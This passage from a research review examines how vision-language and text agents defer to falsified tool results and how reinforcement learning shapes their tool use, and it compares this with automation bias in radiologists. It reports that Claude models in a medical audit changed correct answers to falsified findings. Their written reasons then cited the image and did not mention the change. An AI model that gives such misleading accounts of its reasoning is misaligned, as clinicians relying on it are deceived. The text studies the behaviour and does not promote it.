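On numerical questions, Gemini's accuracy was nine points lower when the list doubled the object's size than when there was no list. With every other error in the table, Gemini was still more accurate than with no list. When Kocour and colleagues gave Flash-Lite a completely irrelevant list, the one for a different room, its accuracy fell about six points below its accuracy from the video alone.

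Natural errors also had mixed effects. Kocour and colleagues used existing reconstruction and segmentation models to build imperfect lists from the videos. These lists raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on the full benchmark from 67.5% to 73.6%. Its answers about distances between objects improved by 17.5 points, but its answers about object size got 7.4 points worse because the list often covered only part of a large object and Gemini reported the listed size. Two open Qwen3-VL models gained significantly from correct lists but not from the imperfect ones.

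### The medical imaging audit

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) measured commission errors directly. The study tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes/no questions drawn at random from VQA-RAD, a public set of clinical questions about X-rays and scans. Each model first saw only the image and gave an answer, its confidence and a one-sentence reason. It then received a false finding, always the negation of the correct one, and answered again.

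The researchers presented the false finding in one of two ways. In the tool condition, the model could call a mock image-analysis tool, which returned the researchers' chosen finding as structured data. In the prose condition, the same finding appeared in the user's message as a quotation attributed to a radiologist.

The table gives commission-error rates for the questions that each model had answered correctly from the image.

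| Model | Correct first answers | False tool result | Only cases where the model called the tool | Tool result plus instruction to verify | Prose attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.2% | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 46.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 76.9% |

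The models differed widely in how often they changed a correct answer after the tool result, but all four changed at least three-quarters of their correct answers after the radiologist's sentence. Opus 5 changed its answer in 1 of 13 cases after the tool result and in 10 of the same 13 after the sentence. Whenever a model changed its answer to a question after the tool result, it also did so after the sentence.

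Models sometimes appeared to resist the tool only because they hadn't called it. They saw the false finding only if they called the tool, and Roy and colleagues counted cases without a call as correct. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases and made 3 errors in those 8, which gives the 37.5% in the table. Opus 5 called the tool in all 13 cases, so missing calls don't explain its low rate.

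Opus 5 mostly disregarded what the tool returned, which protected it from false findings. In 16 of the 18 cases it completed, it gave the same answer whether the tool returned the true finding or the false one. It had answered 13 of the 18 correctly by itself, and these figures imply that the true finding raised that total by at most one.

Haiku 4.5's answer depended on what the tool returned in 16 of 20 cases, although it had answered 18 of the 20 correctly from the image. This is close to displacement as defined earlier, but Roy and colleagues didn't test what Haiku does when the tool returns nothing. Haiku's 90% accuracy without the tool was the highest of the models, compared with 72% for Opus 5. If the more accurate source should prevail, Haiku had the least reason to defer to the tool, though with so few questions the gap could be chance.

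Instructing the models to verify automated findings against the image reduced errors for three of them. The largest change was six cases, for Haiku, and none of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Roy and colleagues tested the instruction only with false findings, so it is unknown whether it adds errors when the tool is right.

The models rarely acknowledged in their written reasons that they had changed their answers. Sonnet 5 judged the reason given for each second answer. In ten of the eleven combinations of model and condition with commission errors, the models never mentioned a conflict with the finding when explaining a wrong answer. In the eleventh, they did so in 2 of 13 reasons. Depending on the combination, 67 to 100% of the reasons cited the image as the basis for the changed answer.

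On one chest X-ray, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm and wrote that "there is no flattening to suggest hyperinflation". After it was given the radiologist's sentence, it reported "hyperexpanded lungs with loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". A doctor who saw only the later text would think Opus 5 had read the X-ray independently. No person checked the judge's labels, so the percentages are less certain than this example.

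The audit has so few cases that it supports the direction of its main result better than its percentages. For Opus 5, nine cases differed between the tool and the sentence, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. The differences for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 remain significant after correction, while those for the other two models don't. But one error in 13 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as 36%, and ten in 13 with a rate from 46% to 95%. Roy and colleagues had planned to test 251 cases and describe the study as a pilot.

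### Source or channel?

The audit can't show that the models gave a finding more weight because it came from a radiologist rather than a tool. The tool returned structured data that the model had requested, whereas the radiologist's finding was unrequested prose in the user's message. The models may favor human experts, discount data from tools, or tend to agree with users. Two rewordings of the radiologist's sentence still produced commission-error rates of at least 54% in every model, but both still attributed the finding to a radiologist and placed it in the user's message.

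Roy and colleagues name two further conditions that would distinguish between these explanations. In one, the user's message includes a finding attributed to a machine, and in the other, the model retrieves a radiologist's finding through a tool.

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) varied source and position separately. They tested two small open medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions from the same dataset. They had each model explain its answer, then altered one clinical detail in the explanation so that it implied a different answer. They returned the altered text to the model under four labels and counted how often the model changed its answer.

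| Label on the altered text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| Your own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |

The label had little effect on MedGemma. LLaVA-Med was less likely to change its answer when the text was labelled as a radiologist's than when it was labelled simply "Evidence", and about as likely to change it for a radiologist's text as for a student's.

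The position of the text had a larger effect on LLaVA-Med than on MedGemma. LLaVA-Med adopted the altered detail in 33% of cases when the text appeared in the prompt as evidence, but in 74% when it appeared as reasoning the model had just written. For MedGemma, the figures were 56% and 62%.

In these two models, a radiologist's name alone doesn't produce a gap like the one in the audit. This makes an explanation based on the channel somewhat more plausible for the Claude models too. It isn't strong evidence, because LLaVA-Med and MedGemma are much weaker models and Bhowal and colleagues didn't deliver any of the text as a tool result.

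### Text against pixels

In most of these tests, the false claim was text and the evidence against it was in an image. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, found that this combination causes problems even without a tool. They placed one false sentence about the image, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both with no added sentence and with a true one.

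On photographs of everyday scenes, ten open models kept an average of 94% of their right answers after a neutral sentence but only 50% after a false one. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description that contained the same fact, the models kept 86% after the false sentence. So the models can reject a false statement, but they do it much less often when they have to check it against an image. The models kept an average of only 47.5% of their right answers even on questions where they had given those answers a probability above 0.99.

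Measurements of attention, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, suggest that the models were still processing the picture. Models that adopted the false claim still attended to the object in question, but their reasoning almost never included doubts about the claim. Prompting the models to check also made them "correct" true statements. A sceptical prompt like the one in the Visual Genome test could have the same side effect.

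In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) tested how a model responds when text contradicts a visual cue. FundusExpert-1B, a one-billion-parameter model for eye images, had to say whether each of 100 retinal photographs showed bleeding or drusen, which are yellow deposits. It scored 58% unaided and 75% when an outline from a commercial detector marked the abnormality. Adding a sentence that named the wrong condition cut accuracy to 46%, even with the outline still there. When the prompt also told the model to describe the visible lesions step by step, accuracy fell to 36%. The model was close to chance when unaided, so giving some weight to the text wasn't unreasonable, but the text also cancelled the benefit of the outline.

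Correct visual evidence doesn't always overcome a misleading expectation either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) paired pictures that break a familiar rule, such as a bird with an unusual number of wings, with prompts that drew attention to the rule. Adding a box, a crop or an enlarged view of the relevant part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but the average effect was weak or negative for several open models.

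Models don't always mention a faulty image. When Wang and colleagues returned visual noise instead of a crop, DeepEyes answered without mentioning the noise.

### How the designs compare

Several of these studies report how many correct answers a model gave up, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Model | Wrong information | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B | Natural tool errors | 14% |
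| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B | False sentence planted in the model's reasoning | 35% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Ten open models, average | The same | 50% |
| Bhowal and colleagues | LLaVA-Med | Altered text labelled as evidence | 32% |
| Bhowal and colleagues | MedGemma | The same | 46% |
| Roy and colleagues | Four Claude models | False tool result | 8–83% |
| Roy and colleagues | Four Claude models | Prose attributed to a radiologist | 77–89% |

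The figures from Bhowal and colleagues come from a version of their test in which they told the models to trust the evidence. Removing that instruction made almost no difference to LLaVA-Med, but MedGemma changed its answer nine points less often.

For Qwen3-VL-30B, the planted sentence overturned more than twice as many right answers as natural errors did. The tasks and the position of the false information differ, but natural errors are also likely to do less damage because many of them don't affect the answer. A detector may mislabel a chair when the question is about a lamp, whereas a planted error is designed to contradict the correct answer.

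Some natural errors may be more harmful than this average suggests, particularly if a tool repeats the same mistake. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) raises this concern about a system in which a VLM uses an image of a page to correct a noisy transcription from the text reader Tesseract. The transcription can help the VLM, but can also mislead it when Tesseract's errors are systematic.

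Within a model family, more capable models tend to defer less to a wrong tool. Opus 5 deferred to the false tool result less often than Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed altered lists less often than Flash-Lite. Across families, size is a poor predictor of deference. In Lyu and colleagues' test on photographs, Gemma-4-26B kept 84% of its right answers, while the larger Qwen3.5-35B kept 54%. Even leading models often defer. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the altered list about two-thirds of the time, and Opus 5 usually deferred to the radiologist's sentence.

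The number of correct answers a model loses by using a tool depends on both its commission-error rate and how often the tool is wrong on questions the model would get right alone. If such questions make up 5% of the total and the model accepts the tool's answer on 40% of them, it loses two correct answers per 100 questions. Tests that plant only false results also don't measure how many answers the model gains by accepting correct results.

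## Comparison with text-only agents and with people

Like VLMs, text-only agents accept wrong results from their tools, such as search engines and code, and radiologists accept them from diagnostic software. Comparing the three helps show which aspects of over-reliance are specific to vision and which occur with any aid.

### Wrong results from search, sub-agents and code

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 language models three tools and falsified the tools' output. The first tool was web search, tested on 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results around a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that summarised papers and novels, and they replaced one main claim in each summary. The third was a code executor for 300 arithmetic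 problems. They changed its output by a factor of up to two and also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer. The *override rate* is the same share, counting only questions the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool, which makes it close to a commission-error rate.

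| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate | Range of override rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 21–76% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 14–49% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 5–60% |

Text-only models also trust tools when they shouldn't, and they differ from one another about as widely as the Claude models did in the medical imaging audit. In a smaller version of the search test, four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false answers and had override rates of 33 to 40%.

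Some of this deference is reasonable, because many of the search questions concern facts that change and a model's memory of them may be out of date. Adoption was highest for fast-changing facts, but the override rate was above one half even for facts that never change. For example, all 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to the monkey Albert II after a falsified search.

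Trusting a code executor is normally sensible too. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided. If an ordinary executor is right 99.8% of the time and the errors are independent, the model's own answer is right in only about 3% of disagreements. Deferring is therefore a good policy until a result looks wrong, as many in these tests did. When Yang and colleagues increased the errors so that outputs were off by a factor of 2 to 100, the models still adopted 24.5% of them, although a rough estimate would have exposed most of those.

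Skill at the task doesn't explain which models defer. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 94.0% of the problems unaided, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano, but its override rate was 7%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Adoption of false search results fell to 12.6% when the result was the wrong kind of answer, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering adopted fewer false results than versions that don't. With the code executor, the largest reasoning version adopted 19.2%, compared with 37.9% for the version without reasoning. Instructions helped less. The most effective instruction in search was to compare results with prior knowledge. It lowered average adoption from 75.4% to 67.6% in the six models tested, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

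How the false content reached the model made a large difference for code and little for the sub-agent. The next table gives override rates for six models that received the same falsehoods as a tool result, in the user's message, or under a heading that marked them as background.

| Content | Tool result | User's message | Background heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 66.7% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
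| Sub-agent's summary | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Output of code | 39.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

In the medical imaging audit, a false finding was far more persuasive in the user's message than in a tool result. The reverse was true for arithmetic, so models don't consistently trust one channel over the other. The arithmetic conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool, and a model without one may work out the sum itself.

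### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Two of the Qwen3 models expose their full reasoning. In runs where they adopted a false number from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, respectively, and contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. When the correct value appeared, the models had worked it out themselves and then deferred to the tool, so the tool had not displaced their own ability.

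Users rarely learn of such doubts. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer. The Claude models in the medical audit likewise gave no indication that they had changed their answers.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) studied the earlier step of noticing that something is wrong. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in simulated environments. In most trials, a fault affected one tool call partway through the task. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error message. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed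 1,694, excluding those in which the planned fault never occurred.

A judge model read what the agent wrote next, without knowing the trial's condition. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly. If agents that missed the fault raised false alarms at that same 26.8% rate, the true detection rates would be about 88% for error messages and 44% for wrong values.

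The agents in these tasks often had no independent way to know the right value. They could only check whether the value they were given fitted the rest of the task, for example whether a fuel level exceeded the size of the tank. An agent that missed the fault had therefore not necessarily abandoned a correct answer. The result is still consistent with Wang and colleagues' test, in which Qwen3-VL-8B coped better with black images than with random crops, since a wrong label from a detector gives no more warning than a random crop does.

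Models that reason before acting flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than models from the same family that don't, although they changed their next action more often. This measure may understate how many faults they noticed, since it counts a fault as missed if the agent didn't write it down. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling two Claude models to check every result, but detection of wrong values stayed at about 60%. In *Tools Fail* (2024), a short disclaimer did improve detection, but those models only had to judge a single output on request.

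### Right answers from weaker arguments

A tool can replace a model's own reasoning even when the tool's output is correct. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this Tool-Induced Myopia. In one example, a model asked to find a minimum derives the answer step by step when it has no tools, but with a code interpreter it tries many values and reports the smallest result without showing that nothing smaller exists.

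They collected 1,679 competition problems for which code is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without the interpreter. They judged the reasoning only where the final answer was correct.

| Average of seven models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution left out | 46.2% | 48.8% |
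| Solution preferred by a judge model | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Step-by-step correctness score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

With code, arithmetic mistakes became rarer, while unjustified assumptions and gaps in logic became more common. The average decline is modest and not universal. The judge narrowly preferred o4-mini's tool-assisted solutions, and preferred Claude Opus 4's by 58.6% to 41.3%. Those two models also gained the most accuracy from the tool, 19.3 and 12.5 points respectively. The correctness score is also a doubtful measure, since GPT-4.1-mini scored far higher than GPT-5, which solved more than twice as many problems.

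Solutions with more tool calls generally had weaker reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take this as evidence that reliance on tools causes the decline, but harder problems probably both prompt more calls and produce weaker arguments. The researchers then read the 70 solutions their measures had marked as most suspicious and found the fault in 54.3% of them. This result supports the measures, but it isn't an estimate of how common the fault is among all solutions.

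Whether using a program to find an answer by trial counts as over-reliance depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants only the number loses little, but a student or mathematician who needs the argument gets a correct answer without it. The same problem arises when a VLM reports a correct measurement from an expert tool but can't point to anything in the image that supports it.

### Correct results that models reject

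The clearest evidence of under-reliance also comes from mathematics. In each test by Xu and colleagues, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the model rejected a correct tool result, which they call "Tool Ignored". In one case, the model had to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The interpreter returned 17, which is correct because the nearest points are $(4, -1)$ and $(-4, -1)$. The model instead answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

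The 15% is a share of wrong answers only, so this doesn't contradict the results with falsified arithmetic. The models also differ. Xu and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that had learned through reinforcement learning to use an interpreter for mathematics. These models' code also warranted more doubt, since it is easier to choose the wrong formula for a competition problem than for a single division.

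A model that can't tell good tool results from bad can both accept bad results and reject good ones. Making it trust tool results more would reduce the second fault but increase the first.

### Automation bias in people

Psychologists studied misplaced trust in machines long before language models could call tools. Mosier and colleagues define *automation bias* as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). It leads to commission errors and to *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

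*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that compared prescribing with software against a control group with no software. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than when they had no software.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with medical images. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

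| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated the same images unaided, so these figures aren't commission-error rates. Correct advice presumably raised the figures in the middle column. If the two sets of images were equally hard, wrong advice made inexperienced readers get wrong at most about three-quarters of the ratings they would otherwise have got right, and very experienced readers at most about 45%. The study also didn't use a real AI system, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures to practice.

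Two experiments from 2026 did include an unaided reading. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten breast-screening readers examine the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, with a commercial AI system only the second time. For cancers the system missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. These misses are omission errors, and a VLM makes a similar error when it reports that an object is absent because a detector returned nothing.

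Where the system wrongly marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when they read alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case that may explain why. On a normal mammogram, the system's marks had suspicion scores of only 10 to 35%. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did so with the marks in view. The low scores may have reassured them in a way that a label without a score couldn't.

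Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because a common genetic test requires that level. In 560 aided judgements, experts switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 29 times. Even so, the aid brought their estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

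The study's automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 cases divided by all judgements, including those where the AI was right. A commission-error rate would be higher because it excludes those judgements. Liu and colleagues' VLM agent, measured on the same basis, gave up a correct answer after a wrong tool result in 43 of 1,000 sampled calls, or about 4%. By this crude measure, the agent and the pathologists look similar.

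### How far the analogy goes

Experience protects people to some extent, much as capability does within some model families. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of healthy scans as unremarkable without false AI marks, but only 23% with them. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. However, each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, and automation bias also affected the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

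The causes are harder to match. The usual explanation for people is that they save effort. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argue that automated cues make people less likely to seek or process other information. Eye-tracking by Taib and colleagues fits this, though the change was small. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 unaided.

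Saving effort doesn't explain the Qwen3 models that worked out the right sum and then reported the wrong one. Agents in that experiment also tended to make more tool calls when the code executor's output was false. Tool-Induced Myopia looks more like saving effort, because the model skips the derivation. But models don't tire, and the reason may simply be that training never rewarded a derivation.

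Time pressure also has no close equivalent in models. When Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists ten seconds per image, the pathologists moved further towards the AI's estimates. They gave up correct answers no more often than without the limit, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. The nearest counterpart for a model is a limit on how much it can reason, and the evidence on that is mixed. Qwen3 adopted false results less often when it reasoned, but Kraishan's reasoning models flagged fewer faults.

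For models, the format of the context can matter more than either. The same false number overrode 39% of correct answers when it appeared as code output and almost none when it appeared in a user's message, although the arithmetic was equally difficult in both cases.

People and models also acquire trust differently. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which gave them a reason to trust the system. A model's trust at the start of a session comes from its training, and it can't learn that a tool is unreliable unless the context contains evidence of the tool's mistakes. Differences in training are the most likely reason why GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are equally good at arithmetic, responded so differently to the same false outputs.

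## What training teaches models about tools

When Wang and colleagues found that most crops had no effect on the answer, they suspected that the models' training was the cause. Developers usually teach tool use in two stages. First, the model imitates example trajectories. Then, in reinforcement learning, it makes several attempts at each question, and a reward determines which attempts become more likely. Under an outcome-only reward, an attempt receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

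### Why useful and pointless calls earn the same

Many of these models learn through GRPO, a method that compares a group of attempts at the same question. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model tries eight times to read a bus number from a photograph and gets it right six times, earning a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

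Training applies that advantage to everything the model wrote in the attempt. Suppose the model read the number from a crop in one correct attempt, but in another correct attempt it read the number from the full photograph and then cropped a tree. Both crop requests get the same 0.58. A sensible crop in a wrong attempt gets −1.73, even if the mistake came later. *TACO* (2026) describes such a tool call as "necessary-but-failed" and proposes not penalizing it.

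Averaged over many attempts, though, the reward does favour useful calls. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected benefit of calling at a point $s$ in a trajectory as

$$\Delta(s) = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{call}) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{skip})$$

If the reward doesn't penalize tool calls, the value of a call is the value of the information it provides, measured by how much it is expected to improve accuracy. Training should therefore make calls more common when they raise accuracy and rarer when they lower it, but it gives the model no reason to drop calls that make no difference. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, add that without a penalty, calling is the best policy even if it improves the chance of a right answer by only 0.0001.

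GRPO also teaches the model nothing from an easy question when all eight attempts are right, because every advantage is then zero. Yet tool calls are most likely to be unnecessary on these questions.

### What a bonus for calling adds

Some developers add a reward for using the tool. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) describes two versions. DeepEyes gets a bonus only if it calls the tool and answers correctly. Pixel Reasoner gets a bonus for calling the tool on questions where it rarely does so, and a penalty for exceeding a call limit.

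A reward bonus for tool use can favor calls that make a model less accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, or 1.1 if the model also used the tool. A model that is right 90% of the time without the tool earns 0.90 on average. If it always calls the tool and its accuracy drops to 82%, it earns slightly more, about 0.902.

Rewards can also teach models to avoid tools. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images, was first trained with a reward whose tool component gave full marks to attempts with no tool calls, and the model learned never to make any. A revised reward added a bonus for making at least one call.

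### Separating the tool from the model's own progress

A model that scores higher after this training may have become better at using tools or better at answering without them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced a method called MED (Measure–Explain–Diagnose) to distinguish the two.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which had not previously been trained with a crop tool, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which had. They used about 15,000 questions, mostly on high-resolution images, and an outcome-only reward. They tested each model with and without the tool at 21 checkpoints, including the starting point, on six benchmarks: V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench and the three levels of VisualProbe.

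MED starts from the *tool gap*, which is accuracy with the tool available minus accuracy without it. The table below uses invented numbers for a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool.

| Result without the tool | Model calls the tool | Model doesn't call, though it could |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (40 questions) | 25 questions, 10 now right | 15 questions, 2 now right |
| Right (60 questions) | 30 questions, 4 now wrong | 30 questions, 3 now wrong |

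With the tool available, the model keeps 53 of its 60 right answers and gains 12 more, so it scores 65. The gap is 5 points, which is also the 12 answers gained minus the 7 lost. Splitting the gains and losses by whether the model called the tool gives four terms:

$$G = \underbrace{10}_{\text{call gain}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{schema gain}} - \underbrace{4}_{\text{call harm}} - \underbrace{3}_{\text{schema harm}} = 5$$

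The *schema* is the description of the tool in the prompt, including its name and the inputs it takes. Schema gains and harms are answers that change when the prompt describes the tool but the model doesn't call it.

The identity holds for any set of questions. Let $F$ be the questions the model gets wrong without the tool and $R$ those it gets right. Accuracy without the tool is $P(R)$. With the tool, accuracy is $P(R) - P(R, \text{now wrong}) + P(F, \text{now right})$, so subtracting $P(R)$ leaves the gains minus the harms. Each of the four terms is also a product of three factors. For call gain, these are

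$$P(F) \times P(\text{call} \mid F) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{call}, F)$$

In the example, the call gain is 0.40 × 0.625 × 0.40, or 0.10. These factors are the share of questions the model fails unaided, how often it calls the tool on those questions, and how often those calls succeed. If the model learned to answer half of the 40 failed questions unaided, its call gain would fall to 5 points even if it called the tool as often and as successfully on the rest. A shrinking call gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become worse with the tool.

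The four terms are a way of counting and don't identify causes, because some answers would change on a rerun anyway.

### More progress without the tool than with it

Both models improved substantially, and most of the improvement also appeared without the tool.

| Average over six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
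| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Calls on failed questions that led to a right answer | 10% | 13% | 41% | 37% |
| Calls on already-right questions that led to a wrong answer | 40% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

In the last two rows, "failed" and "already-right" refer to the model's result without the tool at the same checkpoint.

MED measures how far tool-free accuracy and the tool gap had each moved from their starting values at each checkpoint, then adds up these movements over training. The gap accounts for 30% of the total movement for Qwen2.5-VL (95% interval roughly 20% to 41%) and 22% for Qwen3-VL (roughly 10% to 31%). These figures count movement in either direction, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from tools. For Qwen3-VL, the gap narrowed from about 8 points to 5 because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

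Training took Qwen2.5-VL from scoring 6 points lower with the tool than without it to scoring 2 points higher. Most of this gain came from reducing the harm the tool did. On questions the model could already answer, the share of tool calls that led to a wrong answer fell from 40% to 4%. The MED study concludes that the models learned to use the tool safely but did not master it.

On questions a model failed without the tool, the success rate of tool calls barely changed, and the intervals before and after training overlap for both models. This comparison can understate improvement, though, because the questions a model still fails late in training are harder than those it failed at the start. The researchers therefore also tracked the original set of failed questions. Calls on those succeeded much more often after training, but by then the model could answer many of them without the tool.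 Calls improved little on the questions it failed without the tool both at the start and later.

Human reviewers and Gemini 3 Pro both judged the crop helpful in 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's successful calls and 93% of Qwen3-VL's.

### Training without the tool

To check whether practice with crops had caused the improvement in tool-free accuracy, the researchers repeated the training without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL reached a tool-free accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL reached 67.8%, compared with 68.1%. Across the checkpoints, the two kinds of training differed by less than two points on average.

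This result suggests that DeepEyes' tool-free score, which rose when Zhao and colleagues repeated its training, might have risen just as much if the model had trained without crops. It is also evidence against Wang, Qian and colleagues' worry that a model trained on outcomes alone will stop getting better at answering without tools, since both Qwen models kept improving. A tool that can supply the answer directly, such as a text reader or a counter, would be a harder test.

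The researchers also added a bonus of 0.1 for right answers that involved a tool call. Qwen2.5-VL then made more calls, both on questions it would have failed without one and on questions it would have got right, so call gain and call harm both rose. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which already cropped often.

### Describing a tool the model can't run

Before any of this training, the researchers tested both models with the tool described in the prompt but did not let them run it. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 53.0% to 40.0%. On V\* alone, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 57.1%.

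The two models' scores probably dropped for different reasons. Qwen2.5-VL scored about 42% whether or not it could run the tool, so the tool's description alone can account for nearly all of its loss. Qwen3-VL scored 61.2% when it could run the tool, and its answers without a call showed almost no schema gain or harm. Its 13-point drop therefore probably comes from expecting a crop it couldn't get.

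The fairer baseline for measuring a tool's benefit therefore leaves out the tool's description as well as the tool. Cropping raised the untrained Qwen3-VL's score by 8 points compared with a prompt that didn't mention the tool. Compared with a prompt that described the tool but blocked it, the same cropping would appear to add 21 points, because describing a tool the model couldn't use lowered its baseline score.

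### Failures where the model should have called

Besides making unneeded calls, models can fail to call a tool when they should. The researchers looked at questions from V\*, HR-Bench 4K and the hard level of VisualProbe that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained model still got 370 of these wrong, and it hadn't called the tool on 271 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool on 82.

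If that rate holds for all 271, missed calls account for about 60% of the 370 failures. This is good evidence that the trained model under-uses tools. However, its calls succeeded on only 13% of the questions it failed unaided, so at its current level of skill, calling a tool in every one of these cases might have corrected only a few dozen.

In the other 99 failures, the model did call the zoom tool. The crop showed the wrong place in 52 cases. In 37, it showed enough for a person to answer, but the model still answered wrongly. In the last 10, the target remained too small or unclear after zooming. Because the model also misses calls it needs, a reward that simply made calls rarer would probably make that problem worse.

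### Models that stop calling

Outcome-only training can also make a model stop using its tool almost entirely. Kim and colleagues trained Mini-o3, which could already crop images, on 1,200 questions about the positions and orientations of objects in space. They then tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 such questions on which the original Mini-o3 scored 54.5%.

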